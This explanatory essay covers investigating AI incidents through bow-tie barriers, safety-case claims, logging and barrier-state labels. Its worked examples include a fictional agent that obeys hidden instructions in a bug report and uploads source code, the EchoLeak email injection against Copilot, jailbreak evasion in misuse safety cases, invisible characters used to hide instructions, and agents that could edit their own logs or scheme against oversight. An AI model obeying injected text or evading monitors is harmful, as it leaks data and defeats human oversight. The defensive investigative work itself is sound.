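The claim that the developer will keep the safeguards in place applies to every row. Two more claims concern coverage. The first is that the test requests represent what novices would ask, and the second is that the assistant could raise the risk above the limit only by helping novices along the chosen path. If a well-funded team of specialists used the assistant to cause such harm, investigators would need to question the second coverage claim before questioning the estimate of evasion time.

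The safety case makes no separate claim that refusals and classifiers are independent. It does not need one to estimate risk, because the testers attack both together and any shared weakness shortens the measured time to a successful attack. But testing them together makes it harder to trace an incident to one layer. If the output classifier misses a dangerous answer, the safety case has no claim about that classifier alone to compare with the miss. A developer could fill this gap by recording how each layer responded to every attack during the test.

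To test the claim about evasion time, investigators need to know how long the attacker took, because a single successful jailbreak does not refute it. If testers needed ten hours per request but several novices each needed 20 minutes, the developer probably overestimated the protection. Even then, the chat logs may record only part of the effort, since an attacker could have practised on another account or bought the jailbreak from someone else.

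The claim that the developer will correct problems within a month can also be false. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a simple method of getting the model to answer any question. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so a one-month response was fast enough. They admit that the month is arbitrary and would be too slow for harm that someone could cause in days. If a developer learned on 1 March that a jailbreak was pushing the risk towards the limit, and it still worked on 10 April, the claim about corrections was false, even if the barriers had performed well before.

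Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that helped write their paper, presents the method as one option among several in its summary, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. The paper's claims are still useful to an investigator because many are specific enough to be proved wrong.

### Performance indicators

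A safety case can become outdated without an incident to reveal it. In a dynamic safety case, engineers use data from the running system to check and revise the argument. Denney and Pai do this with indicators that each combine a measurement, a threshold and an amount of use. In the taxiing example, the perception failover may fail at most twice in ten taxi operations under the stated conditions. The indicator is linked to both the barrier and the claim about its effectiveness, so engineers can use a bad result to identify which part of the argument needs attention.

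Denney and Pai are mainly concerned with practical drift, in which people gradually relax safeguards to get more work done and take the absence of accidents as proof that this is safe. In their example, an airport wants to use its runway more efficiently, so the operator lets the aircraft stray further before disengaging the neural network. By the original standard, the failover then fails in four of ten operations, and the recalculated risk of running off the runway is about 50% higher. When the operator also delays emergency braking, the risk reaches about 15 times its original value and exceeds the approved level, although no aircraft has left the runway.

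The method of counting failures has to stay the same when the barrier changes. If the operator had counted failures by the new, looser standard, some would have disappeared from the record. An AI company faces the same temptation when users complain that a classifier blocks harmless questions. It can loosen the classifier, but it should keep counting the dangerous answers that the old setting would have blocked.

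Ten operations are too few for a reliable alarm. If the failover's true integrity is still 0.75, three or more failures in ten will occur 47% of the time, and each time the indicator would give a false alarm. AI developers can often collect far more data. Suppose a company claims that a classifier catches 95% of forbidden requests and tests it with 1,000 planted requests a month. An alarm set at more than 70 misses would rarely sound by chance, but would almost certainly sound if the catch rate fell to 90%.

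The hypothetical developer in the misuse case also keeps red-teaming after release, which gives it a continuing estimate of risk for all the safeguards together. To tell which safeguard is getting weaker, it would need an indicator for each one as well.

### How precise published safety cases are

These links depend on claims that are precise enough to test. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines the safety case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argues in the case that the model is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months.

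Although the case is about inability, it relies on oversight as a safeguard. Its reasoning is that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do so. Barrett and colleagues found that the paper does not specify what this oversight consists of. If an AI agent at Google slipped a harmful change past a code reviewer, an outsider could not tell from the paper whether the assumed oversight had failed or had never been in place.

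The reviewers found similar problems elsewhere in the case. It does not precisely define "severe harm" or "basic situational awareness", and its main claim is about "AI model X in deployment Y". They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. The case does not link its test results to specific safety requirements. It is meant to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but it sets no measurable condition that would invalidate it sooner.

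This review covers only one safety case, which does not rely mainly on safeguards. The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, whose unpublished documents may fill some of the gaps. They could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on a release or had written it as research. They also considered it unusually explicit for a public justification of a model release, which suggests that other justifications would be even harder to link to barriers.

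*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published safety case template for attaching evidence directly to a claim without explaining why the evidence supports it. The claim is that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Without that explanation, an investigator who later finds a flaw in the evidence cannot tell how much of the claim still holds. Investigators should therefore expect to need the developer's internal records, and a developer that wants to learn from incidents should itself record which claim each barrier supports.

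### A sample register

Feakins and colleagues describe the hazard logs that established industries use to track hazards and, in some cases, to assign the work of reducing them. A barrier-to-claim register does a similar job for barriers. Each row contains one claim, worded so that a log could disprove it. The sample below uses invented figures and covers the overnight agent from the previous section.

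| Barrier | Owner | Claim | Evidence | Log that would show failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report filter | Security team | *Rate:* it withholds at least 95% of bug reports with hidden instructions | Monthly test with 1,000 planted reports | Full text of every report the agent received |
| Connection approval | Head of the on-call team | *Rate:* engineers reject at least 90% of dangerous requests | Twenty planted requests a week | Each request as the engineer saw it, with the decision and the time taken |
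| Firewall | Network team | *In place:* it runs whenever the agent does, with no exception older than 24 hours | Automatic check every hour | History of changes to the firewall's rules |
| Firewall | Network team | *Coverage:* every connection from the test servers passes through it | Engineers try every other route each quarter | Traffic records from the network switches |
| Database login | Database administrator | *Coverage:* the agent cannot obtain a password for live records | Nightly scan of the test servers | Database record of logins and their origin |
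| Backup | Operations team | *Rate:* at least 99% of restores recover the records with no more than 24 hours of changes missing | Monthly trial restore, too few so far to confirm 99% | Backup and restore records |
| Transfer cut-off | Network team | *Coverage:* it counts all data sent to unlisted addresses, including small batches | Weekly test with a file split into 100 parts | Traffic records from the network switches |
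| Connection approval and firewall | Head of security | *Independence:* no single mistake can open both | Review of who can change each list | Change histories of both lists |

The last column needs particular care because a barrier's own log may not show its failure. The firewall cannot record a connection that bypassed it, so the company needs traffic records from the switches. The report filter's log lists the reports it flagged, but a hidden instruction it missed will appear only in the text the agent received.

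A full register for this agent would have at least 18 rows, one for each of the three claims about each of its six barriers, plus the claims about independence. If the company cannot write them all at once, it should start with the transfer cut-off, the last protection for the source code.

The company should also keep dated copies of the register where neither the agent nor the barriers' owners can edit them. Investigators can then judge each barrier by the claim in force on the day of the incident, even if someone has since reworded it.

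## Gathering evidence and reconstructing the path of the incident

To compare what a barrier did with what it was claimed to do, investigators need to know how it behaved on the day of the incident. That evidence can disappear quickly, often because engineers are repairing the system. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that engineers at Microsoft ended 15.2% of the serious incidents studied with a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the software or its settings. A rollback can end an incident quickly, but it may overwrite the settings that caused it.

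Engineers should stop the harm first, then copy the logs, settings and software versions before changing anything else. Under the European Union (EU) AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system that is investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the causes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists changing settings, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files as examples of such alterations.

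### Working back from the harm

Investigators start with the harm or near miss, because that is usually what someone noticed. They work back to the top event and then to the threat, asking at each step what must have happened just before. They also check the bow-tie for every barrier that should have acted between steps.

In an invented version of the overnight agent example, a developer finds the company's unreleased source code on a public website at 09:20 on Tuesday. Traffic records from the network switches show that 12 megabytes left a test server at 01:14 for an address at a commercial hosting service. That connection is the top event, because it took the agent outside its twelve test servers. The agent had asked for permission to connect ten seconds earlier. The threat was a set of hidden instructions to upload the code, contained in a bug report the agent had read two minutes before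 asking.

| Time | Event | Barrier that should have acted | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 16:05 | An engineer opens a firewall exception for the hosting service, to install an update | None yet | Firewall change history |
| Monday 21:40 | The bug report arrives, and the report filter passes it with a score of 0.31 against a threshold of 0.50 | Report filter | Filter log and full text of the report |
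| Tuesday 01:12:05 | The agent reads the report | None | Agent's activity log |
| Tuesday 01:14:10 | The agent asks to connect, and the on-call engineer approves four seconds later | Connection approval | Approval log |
| Tuesday 01:14:20 | The agent connects to the hosting service (top event) | Firewall | Switch traffic records |
| Tuesday 01:14:21 | The agent starts uploading 12 megabytes of code | Transfer cut-off | Switch traffic records |
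| Tuesday 09:20 | A developer finds the code online | None | Developer's message |

The transfer cut-off should have closed the connection after one megabyte, but its log has no entries for that night. Investigators working only from the logs might have overlooked it, but these investigators check it because it is on the bow-tie. The configuration history then shows why the log is empty. The cut-off counts only data sent to unlisted addresses, and it takes its list from the firewall, so the exception that let the agent through the firewall also stopped the cut-off from counting the transfer. An engineer had added that exception more than five hours before the bug report arrived, so a timeline that began with the threat would have missed it.

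Investigators also need to check that the clocks agree. If the approval system's clock ran 20 seconds fast, its log would put the approval after the connection, and the agent would appear to have bypassed the engineer.

The timeline follows only one path, and the same attack may have succeeded on other nights. The company should search its older logs for the same hidden text and for other uploads to the hosting service, much as Anthropic searched its transcripts after its models reached real systems during security tests.

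### The record each barrier should leave

The record of an active barrier should cover detection, decision and action, so that investigators can tell which step went wrong.

| Barrier | Record it should leave | Question the record helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model's refusal | Full prompt and answer, model version, and the developer's standing instructions | Did the model refuse, comply or partly comply? |
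| Input or output classifier | Exact text checked, score, threshold, classifier version and action taken | Did the classifier misjudge the text, or was the threshold too high? |
| Sandbox or firewall | The agent's tool calls, traffic recorded outside the sandbox, and the history of the rules | Did the agent use an open route or find a way round? |
| Permission prompt | The request as the person saw it, the decision, the time taken and the number of earlier requests | Could the person have recognised the danger? |
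| Live monitoring | Times of the alert, of the first human response and of the action that followed | Did the delay come from the software or from the staff? |
| Account ban | Reason for the ban, when it took effect and any known links to other accounts | Did the user return under another name? |

A classifier's score is hard to interpret without the threshold that applied at the time. The report filter gave the malicious bug report a score of 0.31. If the security team had raised the threshold from 0.30 to 0.50 a month earlier to reduce false alarms, investigators should examine that decision, because the old threshold would have stopped the report. A score of 0.02 would instead have meant that the filter failed to recognise the instructions at all, and no practical threshold would have helped. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) recommend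 a complete, time-stamped history of such changes, including updates to models, safety layers and access to tools.

The log should contain the exact text, because what an investigator sees on screen may be incomplete. Chen and colleagues describe characters that are invisible to users but readable by a language model. An attacker could use them to hide instructions, so engineers wrote code to delete them from users' requests. If a company logs only the cleaned text, the record of an attempted attack will look like an ordinary request. The company should log the text both before and after cleaning.

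How long the company keeps these records also matters. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing by default. These limits protect privacy but can distort the evidence. Records of a detected attack may last two years, while those of a missed one disappear after a month unless someone reports it in time. Anyone judging the monitoring from old logs would then overestimate how well it worked. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for longer when an agent's work is especially risky, such as when it can make purchases from a user's accounts.

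### When a record is missing

The meaning of a missing log entry depends on what the barrier normally logs. If an output classifier logs every answer it checks but has no entry for a harmful answer that reached a user, it probably never checked that answer. If the log is also empty for the surrounding twenty minutes, the classifier may have crashed, or only its logging may have stopped. If the classifier logs only the answers it blocks, the missing entry gives investigators no new information, because they already know this answer was not blocked.

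Other records can sometimes settle the question. For example, if the classifier runs on its own server, network records may show whether the answer was sent there. If nothing settles it, investigators should say that they do not know what the barrier did. A missing log counts against any claim that the company can audit the classifier, but it does not disprove a claim that the classifier catches 95% of forbidden answers.

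Someone may also have deleted the entry, possibly the agent itself if it could edit its own logs. Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing logs in a form that reveals unauthorised changes and recording who opens them. In the overnight example, the switch records are valuable partly because the agent cannot edit them.

### Explaining why the agent acted

The timeline shows that the agent uploaded the code after reading the hidden instructions, but not why it obeyed them. Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for this second question, based on methods that aviation investigators use to study human error. It has three kinds of cause, each with its own evidence:

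- **System factors** come from how people built the agent. They include its training data and training methods, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and its scaffolding, the software that connects the model to users and tools. Investigators can test for them with the system prompt, scaffolding logs, technical documentation and records of recent changes.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular task and its surroundings, such as a vague request, a tool with too many permissions or a web page containing malicious text. The evidence is the user's prompt, the outside material the agent read, and the version, permissions and state of each tool.
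- **Cognitive errors** are observable faults in how the agent noticed information, interpreted it, chose what to do or carried out its choice. The evidence is the agent's outputs, its actions and its written reasoning, although that reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its decision.

System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which come immediately before the incident. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe behaviour and do not assume that an agent thinks like a person.

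One of their examples is a prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that causes an agent to send a user's private information to a third party. A system factor could be poor input sanitisation, which is meant to remove dangerous text before the model reads it. A contextual factor could be the web page that contained the text. They suggest improving the sanitisation and blocking sites known to carry such text.

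These factors do not correspond neatly to the parts of a bow-tie. If the top event is "the agent acts on a stranger's instructions", the malicious page is the threat, and sanitisation and site blocking are both prevention barriers. The framework instead treats sanitisation as part of the system and site blocking as a change to the context. It also puts poor sanitisation in the same category as flawed training data, although of the two, only sanitisation can stop an attack.

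Investigators who look only for factors behind an agent's misbehavior can overlook a barrier that never existed. If nothing checked the agent's outgoing messages, they could easily miss that gap because it did not cause the agent to obey the page. The bow-tie diagram shows the gap as a line with no barrier between the top event and the leaked information, but it doesn't show why the agent obeyed.

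Investigators can mark the barriers first and then use the framework to explain each failure. If the sanitisation failed, the change records may show that an engineer removed a rule the week before. If the agent leaked far more than its task required, the tool records may show that the user had given it access to an entire mailbox.

EchoLeak shows how much of this an outsider can do. It was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, that researchers reported in 2025 and Microsoft then fixed. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. From public information, Ezell and colleagues concluded that Copilot's scaffolding had neither filtered out the instructions nor detected the data leaving. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had recognised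 them as malicious and complied anyway. An outsider can thus mark two points where a barrier should have acted, but needs Microsoft's records to find out whether either point had one and, if so, why it did not work.

### Incidents that monitors and databases miss

An incident has to be noticed before it can be investigated, and automatic monitors miss many. Chen and colleagues studied incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024. People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of them, compared with 13.7% in a sample from the company's other cloud services. False alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents that monitors reported in the AI services, compared with 3.8% in the other services. Two possible explanations are that nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and that many of their monitors were adapted from tools built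 for other kinds of service.

Sidhu and colleagues cite the 38.3% as a sign of systemic gaps in automated monitoring. The figure is weaker evidence about safety monitoring, because most of the incidents had little to do with misuse or harmful behaviour. Among the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues classified, 85.5% involved poor performance or failed deployments. Only 3.8% involved a malfunctioning content filter, and some of those filters had blocked harmless text. The data come from one company and end in early 2024. They also exclude incidents that neither a monitor nor a person detected, so the true share that monitors missed could be higher.

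Even so, the study suggests that companies should treat complaints as evidence. A complaint is most useful if investigators can trace it directly to the logs. OpenAI's feedback process, for example, lets users include a conversation's ID, which the company can use to find the records.

Near misses are harder to collect. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries monitor them systematically, but AI has no widely adopted system for this. Without near misses, a barrier's record badly overstates how often it fails. Suppose a firewall blocks 98 of 100 forbidden connections and the other two cause harm. A database of harmful incidents would contain only those two, so the firewall's failure rate would appear to be 100% instead of 2%.

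Existing public databases cannot correct this, because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions that rarely include activity logs. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose a voluntary, anonymised database at the US standards agency NIST, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. They also want insurers to encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. If those reports covered every barrier on the path, they could supply much of the missing evidence.

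### What official reports must say about causes

Regulators could also collect this evidence, but most official reporting schemes include no question about which safeguard failed. The clearest exception is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which covers the models that pose the greatest risks, agree to report the root causes of serious incidents, including "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations". "Mitigations" here means safeguards in general, including those shown in a bow-tie as prevention barriers.

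The Commission has published a reporting template to go with the Code. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, explains that the initial report can omit the root cause analysis. The final report must include it and is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Developers must also describe related patterns, which may include near misses, but only as part of a report on a serious incident. They do not have to list which safeguards worked or were missing, or say which claim in a safety case proved false.

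Providers of high-risk systems get a more general form, the European Commission's draft *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025). It has free-text boxes for what went wrong, the likely cause and, in the final report, possible root causes, but no field for safeguards. The closest item is a question about whether the provider has reviewed its risk assessment and still considers it adequate. A careful provider could use the answer to identify a false safeguard claim, but a less careful one could tick "yes" without explanation.

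The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a more structured framework. According to Sidhu and colleagues, reporters say whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can choose more specific causes such as human error, intentional misuse or overreliance on the system. Reporters can also describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. A broken output filter would fit under the wider system, but Sidhu and colleagues mention no separate question about safeguards.

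California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report the defeat of a safeguard in one situation. According to Sidhu and colleagues, its definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this clearly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer could hardly describe such an incident without mentioning the controls. For other incidents, the law as passed does not require a cause, only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

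Sidhu and colleagues propose a template with a field for known safeguards relevant to the incident. Their checklist of suspected causes includes problems with data, models and governance, but omits failed safeguards. A regulator could close this gap by asking for one row per barrier, stating what the barrier should have done, what it did and which record shows this.

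## Deciding the state of each barrier

Once investigators have the records of the overnight agent's incident, they assign each barrier one of six states: held, failed, insufficient, absent, removed on purpose or not challenged. Calling every barrier "failed" would hide the different repairs the company needs: a better report filter, a stricter rule about firewall exceptions and a redesigned transfer cut-off.

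### Three established procedures

Three procedures from other industries also assess each barrier in an accident separately. They use different labels, and different methods to find out why a barrier did not work.

The Tripod Beta procedure grew out of Shell's research into its own accidents. *The Tripod Beta user guide* (Energy Institute, 2023) divides an investigation into three questions: what happened, how it happened and why. To describe what happened, investigators break the accident into steps in which a hazard acts on an object and produces an event. *Tripod Beta*, a guide by the software company Wolters Kluwer, says they then look for barriers by asking what should have prevented exposure to the hazard and what should have protected the object from it. For the leaked source code, limiting which files the agent can open would keep it away from the code, and encryption would protect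 the code even if the agent sent it out.

Investigators using Tripod Beta label each barrier effective, failed or missing, and treat "inadequate" as a rare type of failure. Below each failed barrier they write an immediate cause, a precondition and an underlying cause. The immediate cause is a human act, such as the on-call engineer approving the agent's connection after four seconds. The precondition is the situation that encouraged the act, perhaps having to review sixty requests a night. The underlying cause lies in the organisation, which may never have worked out how many requests one person can check. A missing barrier has no immediate cause. In BowTie Pro, a software guide based on Tripod, investigators link it directly to an underlying cause.

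Barrier Failure Analysis (BFA) has fewer rules. Wolters Kluwer's *Effortlessly organize the evidence* describes it as a chain of events, the barriers designed to stop that chain, and up to three levels of cause beneath each barrier. The levels are the immediate cause, the context that made it possible and the weakness in the wider system. BFA has no standard list of causes, so each organisation develops its own categories. To record barrier states, investigators can use the five labels that McCulloch defines:

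- An *effective* barrier worked, and investigators are confident it will work again.
- An *unreliable* barrier also worked, but there is evidence that it might not next time.
- An *inadequate* barrier met its specification without stopping the incident.
- A *failed* barrier was once in place and then stopped doing its job, including because someone removed it or turned it off.
- A *missing* barrier never got as far as full installation.

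BFA suits AI safeguards because the immediate cause doesn't have to be a human act. Investigators can record the report filter's low score for the malicious bug report as the immediate cause, then ask about the filter's training examples and who chose the threshold. Tripod Beta requires them to find a human act first. However, BFA does not require barriers to be independent or sufficient, so investigators still need to apply the tests from CCPS and EI.

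BSCAT, from the risk-management company DNV, adds barriers to DNV's older Systematic Cause Analysis Technique (SCAT). In SCAT, investigators trace a loss back to an immediate cause, then to a basic cause such as a high workload, and finally to a "lack of control", choosing each from a standard chart. "Lack of control" here means a weak management standard or poor compliance with one, not the top event of a bow-tie. In BSCAT, investigators label each barrier as having worked, failed or performed below expectations, and repeat the SCAT analysis for every barrier that did not work properly. Eriksen and Bennett (2013), both of DNV, argue that this is easier than analysing the whole accident at once, because a single barrier fails for simpler reasons than all the barriers together.

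DNV added barriers because better management systems alone had improved safety less than expected. Pitblado and Fisher (2012), in *A novel investigation approach linking to risk assessment*, recall a belief in the early 1990s that such systems could make process safety at least five times better. The improvement in major accidents was much smaller, which they attribute to a lack of attention to barriers. Pitblado, Potts and colleagues (2015), in *A method for barrier-based incident investigation*, present BSCAT as simple enough for trained supervisors to use on every incident and near miss. Its drawback for AI incidents is that its chart, according to Wolters Kluwer, covers occupational safety and process risks such as fires and explosions. An AI company would have to add causes such as "someone changed a threshold without testing it".

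Most people who describe these procedures also sell related software or services, so their claims about ease of use deserve some caution. The choice of procedure matters less than using the same labels every time. The table shows how the labels correspond.

| State | BFA, with McCulloch's labels | Tripod Beta | BSCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | Effective or unreliable | Effective | Worked |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed or below expectations |
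| Insufficient | Inadequate | Inadequate | Failed or below expectations |
| Absent | Missing | Missing | No separate label |
| Removed on purpose | Failed | Failed | No separate label |
| Not challenged | No label | "Control not reached" in BowTie Pro | No label |

A barrier that someone removed on purpose should have its own label because the company has to examine the decision to remove it, and repairing the barrier would not help. *Barriers and root cause analysis* (2018) has the closest existing label, a category for available barriers that workers chose not to use.

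### Five questions for each barrier

Investigators can find the state of a barrier by asking these questions in order:

1. Had someone in the company deliberately switched the barrier off, or exempted this path from it? If yes, the state is **removed on purpose**.
2. Was the barrier installed and running? If no, it is **absent**.
3. Did the incident get as far as the point where the barrier should have acted? If no, it is **not challenged**.
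4. Did the barrier stop the path or, in the case of a mitigation barrier, limit the harm as much as its standard requires? If yes, it **held**.
5. Did the barrier work as specified? If yes, it is **insufficient**. If no, it **failed**.

The questions about removal and absence come first because a missing barrier is worth knowing about even if an earlier barrier stopped the incident. They concern the barrier's state before the attack on it began. If the agent switches off the firewall, that is part of the attack, and investigators should judge whether the firewall ought to have withstood it. If investigators cannot answer a question from the records, they should write "unknown" and note which question it was.

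Each state has a simple example in AI:

- **Held:** An agent tries to delete a live table, and the database rejects the command because the agent has no password.
- **Failed:** An output classifier reads plainly worded instructions for breaking into a hospital's network and labels them harmless.
- **Insufficient:** The same classifier reads only text, and the model gives the instructions as an image.
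- **Absent:** The safety case states that an alert from the monitor halts the agent, but engineers never connected the two.
- **Removed on purpose:** A manager turns off permission prompts for a weekend so that the agent can finish moving files.
- **Not challenged:** The model refuses a forbidden request, so the output classifier has no harmful answer to block.

A classifier that crashed an hour before the incident is also absent, because it was not running when the harmful answer arrived. McCulloch would call it failed. The difference matters because a safety case may include separate figures for how often the classifier runs and how well it works when running.

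The hardest distinction is between a failed barrier and an insufficient one. Wolters Kluwer's *Barrier effectiveness* separates a barrier's reliability from its adequacy. Adequacy is how far the barrier would interrupt a particular scenario when working properly, so it can vary between scenarios. Defensive driving, for example, is a barrier against several road threats but works better against some than others.

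Whether the on-call engineer's approval failed or was insufficient depends on what the screen showed. If it showed that the agent wanted to upload source code to an unknown address, the engineer could have recognised the danger, and the approval step failed. If it showed only the name of a familiar hosting service, even a careful engineer would probably have approved the request, so the step worked as designed but was insufficient. Retraining the engineer might help in the first case, but not in the second.

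Investigators should judge a barrier against the standard in force on the day of the incident, not against its settings. Under the standard in the company's register, the report filter withholds reports with hidden instructions. The filter passed a report that contained them, so it failed. It still failed even though the report scored below its threshold, because the threshold is only a setting.

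### Barriers in series

Barriers on one path are in series, so harm at the end means that none of them stopped it. Pitblado, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamic Barrier Management*, express the risk as a function of three things:

*frequency of the threat × (PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ) × consequence*

Multiplying the probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) assumes that the barriers fail independently. But one barrier that stops the path completely prevents the harm, whether or not the barriers share a weakness. If harm occurred, no barrier stopped the path completely, so the answer to "which safeguard failed?" is usually a list.

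The list for the leaked source code has four entries. The report filter failed. Connection approval either failed or was insufficient, depending on what the engineer saw. The firewall counts as removed on purpose because an engineer had exempted the hosting service from it. The transfer cut-off was insufficient, because it ran all night and counted the data it was designed to count, and nobody had decided to exempt the hosting service from it. The database login and the backup were not challenged, because they protect the customer records, which the agent never touched. Investigators need to replay the incident to find out which single repair would have prevented the leak, since the list does not show this.

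If the firewall had had no exception and had blocked the connection, its state would have been "held". The cut-off would not have been challenged, and the report filter and connection approval would have had the same states as before. This near miss would have revealed two of the same weaknesses without the company losing its code, and it would have tested the firewall under real conditions. Pitblado and colleagues value incidents as tests because a barrier can pass a scheduled test and still fail in a real incident.

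An incident can also stop by luck. If the hosting service were offline at 01:14, the upload would fail even though no barrier had stopped it. Investigators using BowTie Pro mark a consequence as "not reached" if a barrier prevented it, and as "reached but a near miss" if only chance did.

### From the state to the claim

Each state points to a different part of the safety case.

| State | What it affects in the safety case | What investigators should do next |
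|---|---|---|
| Held | The claimed rate, as one success in its favour | Add a success to the barrier's record |
| Failed | The claimed rate | Compare the number of failures with the number of challenges |
| Insufficient | The claim that the barrier covers the threats on its path | Look for other threats that could get through in the same way |
| Absent | The claim that the barrier is in place | Find out how long it was missing and whether it is missing elsewhere |
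| Removed on purpose | The stated conditions of use | Find out who approved the removal and whether the safety case allowed it |
| Not challenged | Nothing | Leave the barrier's record unchanged |

The firewall shows why "removed on purpose" needs its own row. According to the register, the firewall runs whenever the agent does, with no exception older than 24 hours. That was true, since the exception was nine hours old when the agent used it. The problem was that the company let the agent work while the exception was open. If the safety case assumed no open exceptions, the company was using the agent outside the stated conditions. If it allowed exceptions of up to 24 hours, its writers had accepted a nightly gap that they may not have noticed.

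The exception also disabled the transfer cut-off. The register includes a claim that no single mistake can open both connection approval and the firewall, but no such claim about the firewall and the cut-off. Investigators should report this shared weakness separately, because neither barrier's state shows it.

### One failure against a claimed rate

A single failure does not refute a claim that a barrier stops 99% of attempts, just as one missed command did not refute the 95% claimed for the monitor in the example of the deleted customer records. If a barrier meets the 99% claim exactly, the chance that it fails at least once in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so its developer should still expect incidents.

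To judge a claim that a barrier fails 1% of the time, investigators need to know how many attempts it faced. Suppose it failed twice in a month. If it faced 500 attempts, that is fewer than the five failures expected under the claim. If it faced only 20, two or more failures would occur less than 2% of the time, and the company should doubt the claim. Investigators can't distinguish these cases using the incident report alone. They should also count different attacks rather than repetitions, since someone who finds one text that gets past a classifier can send it a thousand times.

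One confirmed failure refutes a claim of "never", and many claims mean "never" without using the word. For example, the register states that the agent "cannot obtain a password for live records" and that "every connection" passes through the firewall. If the agent finds such a password in an old file, the claim about passwords is false, even if the agent found none on 10,000 earlier nights.

The company may then want to replace "cannot" with "99.9% of the time", but that is a new claim and needs new evidence. To support it with 95% confidence, the company would need roughly 3,000 independent challenges in a row without a failure, because a barrier with a true success rate of 99.9% or worse has at most about a 5% chance of such a run. The company would also need to fix the weakness first, because an agent that has found the file once can find it again.

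### Common errors

The order of the barriers makes no difference when their failure probabilities are multiplied together. People still often blame the last barrier because it was closest to the harm, which in the overnight incident would mean redesigning the transfer cut-off and leaving the report filter alone. Pitblado and colleagues measure a barrier's importance by how much the risk rises when it stops working. On a single path, losing a barrier that fails once in ten demands makes the risk ten times higher, and losing one that fails once in a hundred makes it a hundred times higher. By the rates in the company's register, losing the report filter would raise the risk from hidden instructions twentyfold, compared with tenfold for connection approval, although approval acts later. This calculation again assumes that the barriers fail independently, and it understates the importance of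 a barrier that protects several paths.

Counting an unchallenged barrier as a success overstates its reliability. Suppose a filter and then a firewall protect one path, and attackers try it 100 times. The filter stops 95 attempts, the firewall stops four and one succeeds. Only five attempts reached the firewall, so its success rate is 80%. Counting the 95 attempts that never reached it as successes would raise that rate to 99%.

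Some investigators stop once they have identified a person's mistake. *Beyond "root cause: human error"* (Furniss and Avery, 2026) describes accident reports that list human error as the root cause and retraining the operator as the remedy. A few months later, something very similar happens to another person on another shift. Pitblado and Fisher point out that early accident researchers attributed 90% of accidents to employees and only about 1% to employers, which led to little more than advice to be careful. AI investigators can stop in the same way, at "The model made a mistake, so we retrained it", without finding out why no other barrier caught the mistake.

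Giving each level of cause a purpose helps investigators avoid stopping too early or going too far. Wolters Kluwer's *5 reasons why analysing barrier failures is better than 5-why* (2018), a guest post by the consultancy Slice Risk, criticises the technique of asking "why?" five times because an analyst can stop at "warning signs were absent" without asking why, or continue until every accident comes down to "poor safety culture". Barrier failure analysis (BFA) requires the analyst to give a specific cause, its context and a weakness in the system. Even so, an incident may not have a single root cause. Peerally et al. (2016), who write about hospital investigations, argue that the term "root cause analysis" encourages a simple, linear story when several causes may have interacted.

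Investigators should mark a barrier absent only if a document from before the incident, such as the bow-tie, the safety case or a standard the company had adopted, called for it. McCulloch gives the example of a fire extinguisher that a standard required but the company never bought. If investigators decide after source code appears online that a second engineer should have approved every upload, but nobody had planned for that approval, they should list it as a recommendation. If a path had no planned barrier, they should report this as a weakness in the design.

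A company that draws its first bow-tie after an incident is especially likely to make this mistake. Wolters Kluwer's *Incident analysis methods* warns that this timing restricts the free thinking needed to identify other scenarios. A diagram drawn the week after the leak may have five boxes on the path to the hosting service and none on the path to the customer records. The company can reduce this risk by asking people who don't know the details of the incident to draw the other paths.

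### Records across many incidents

McCulloch's proposal to collect findings on the company's bow-tie requires many incidents, but fully investigating every near miss takes too long. Scenario-based incident registration (SIR) is a shorter alternative. Verschoor and Zitman (2019), in *Opportunities to Enhance Barrier Management Through Incident Analysis*, describe it as an online form built from the company's existing bow-ties. People can use it to report an incident without knowing what a bow-tie is.

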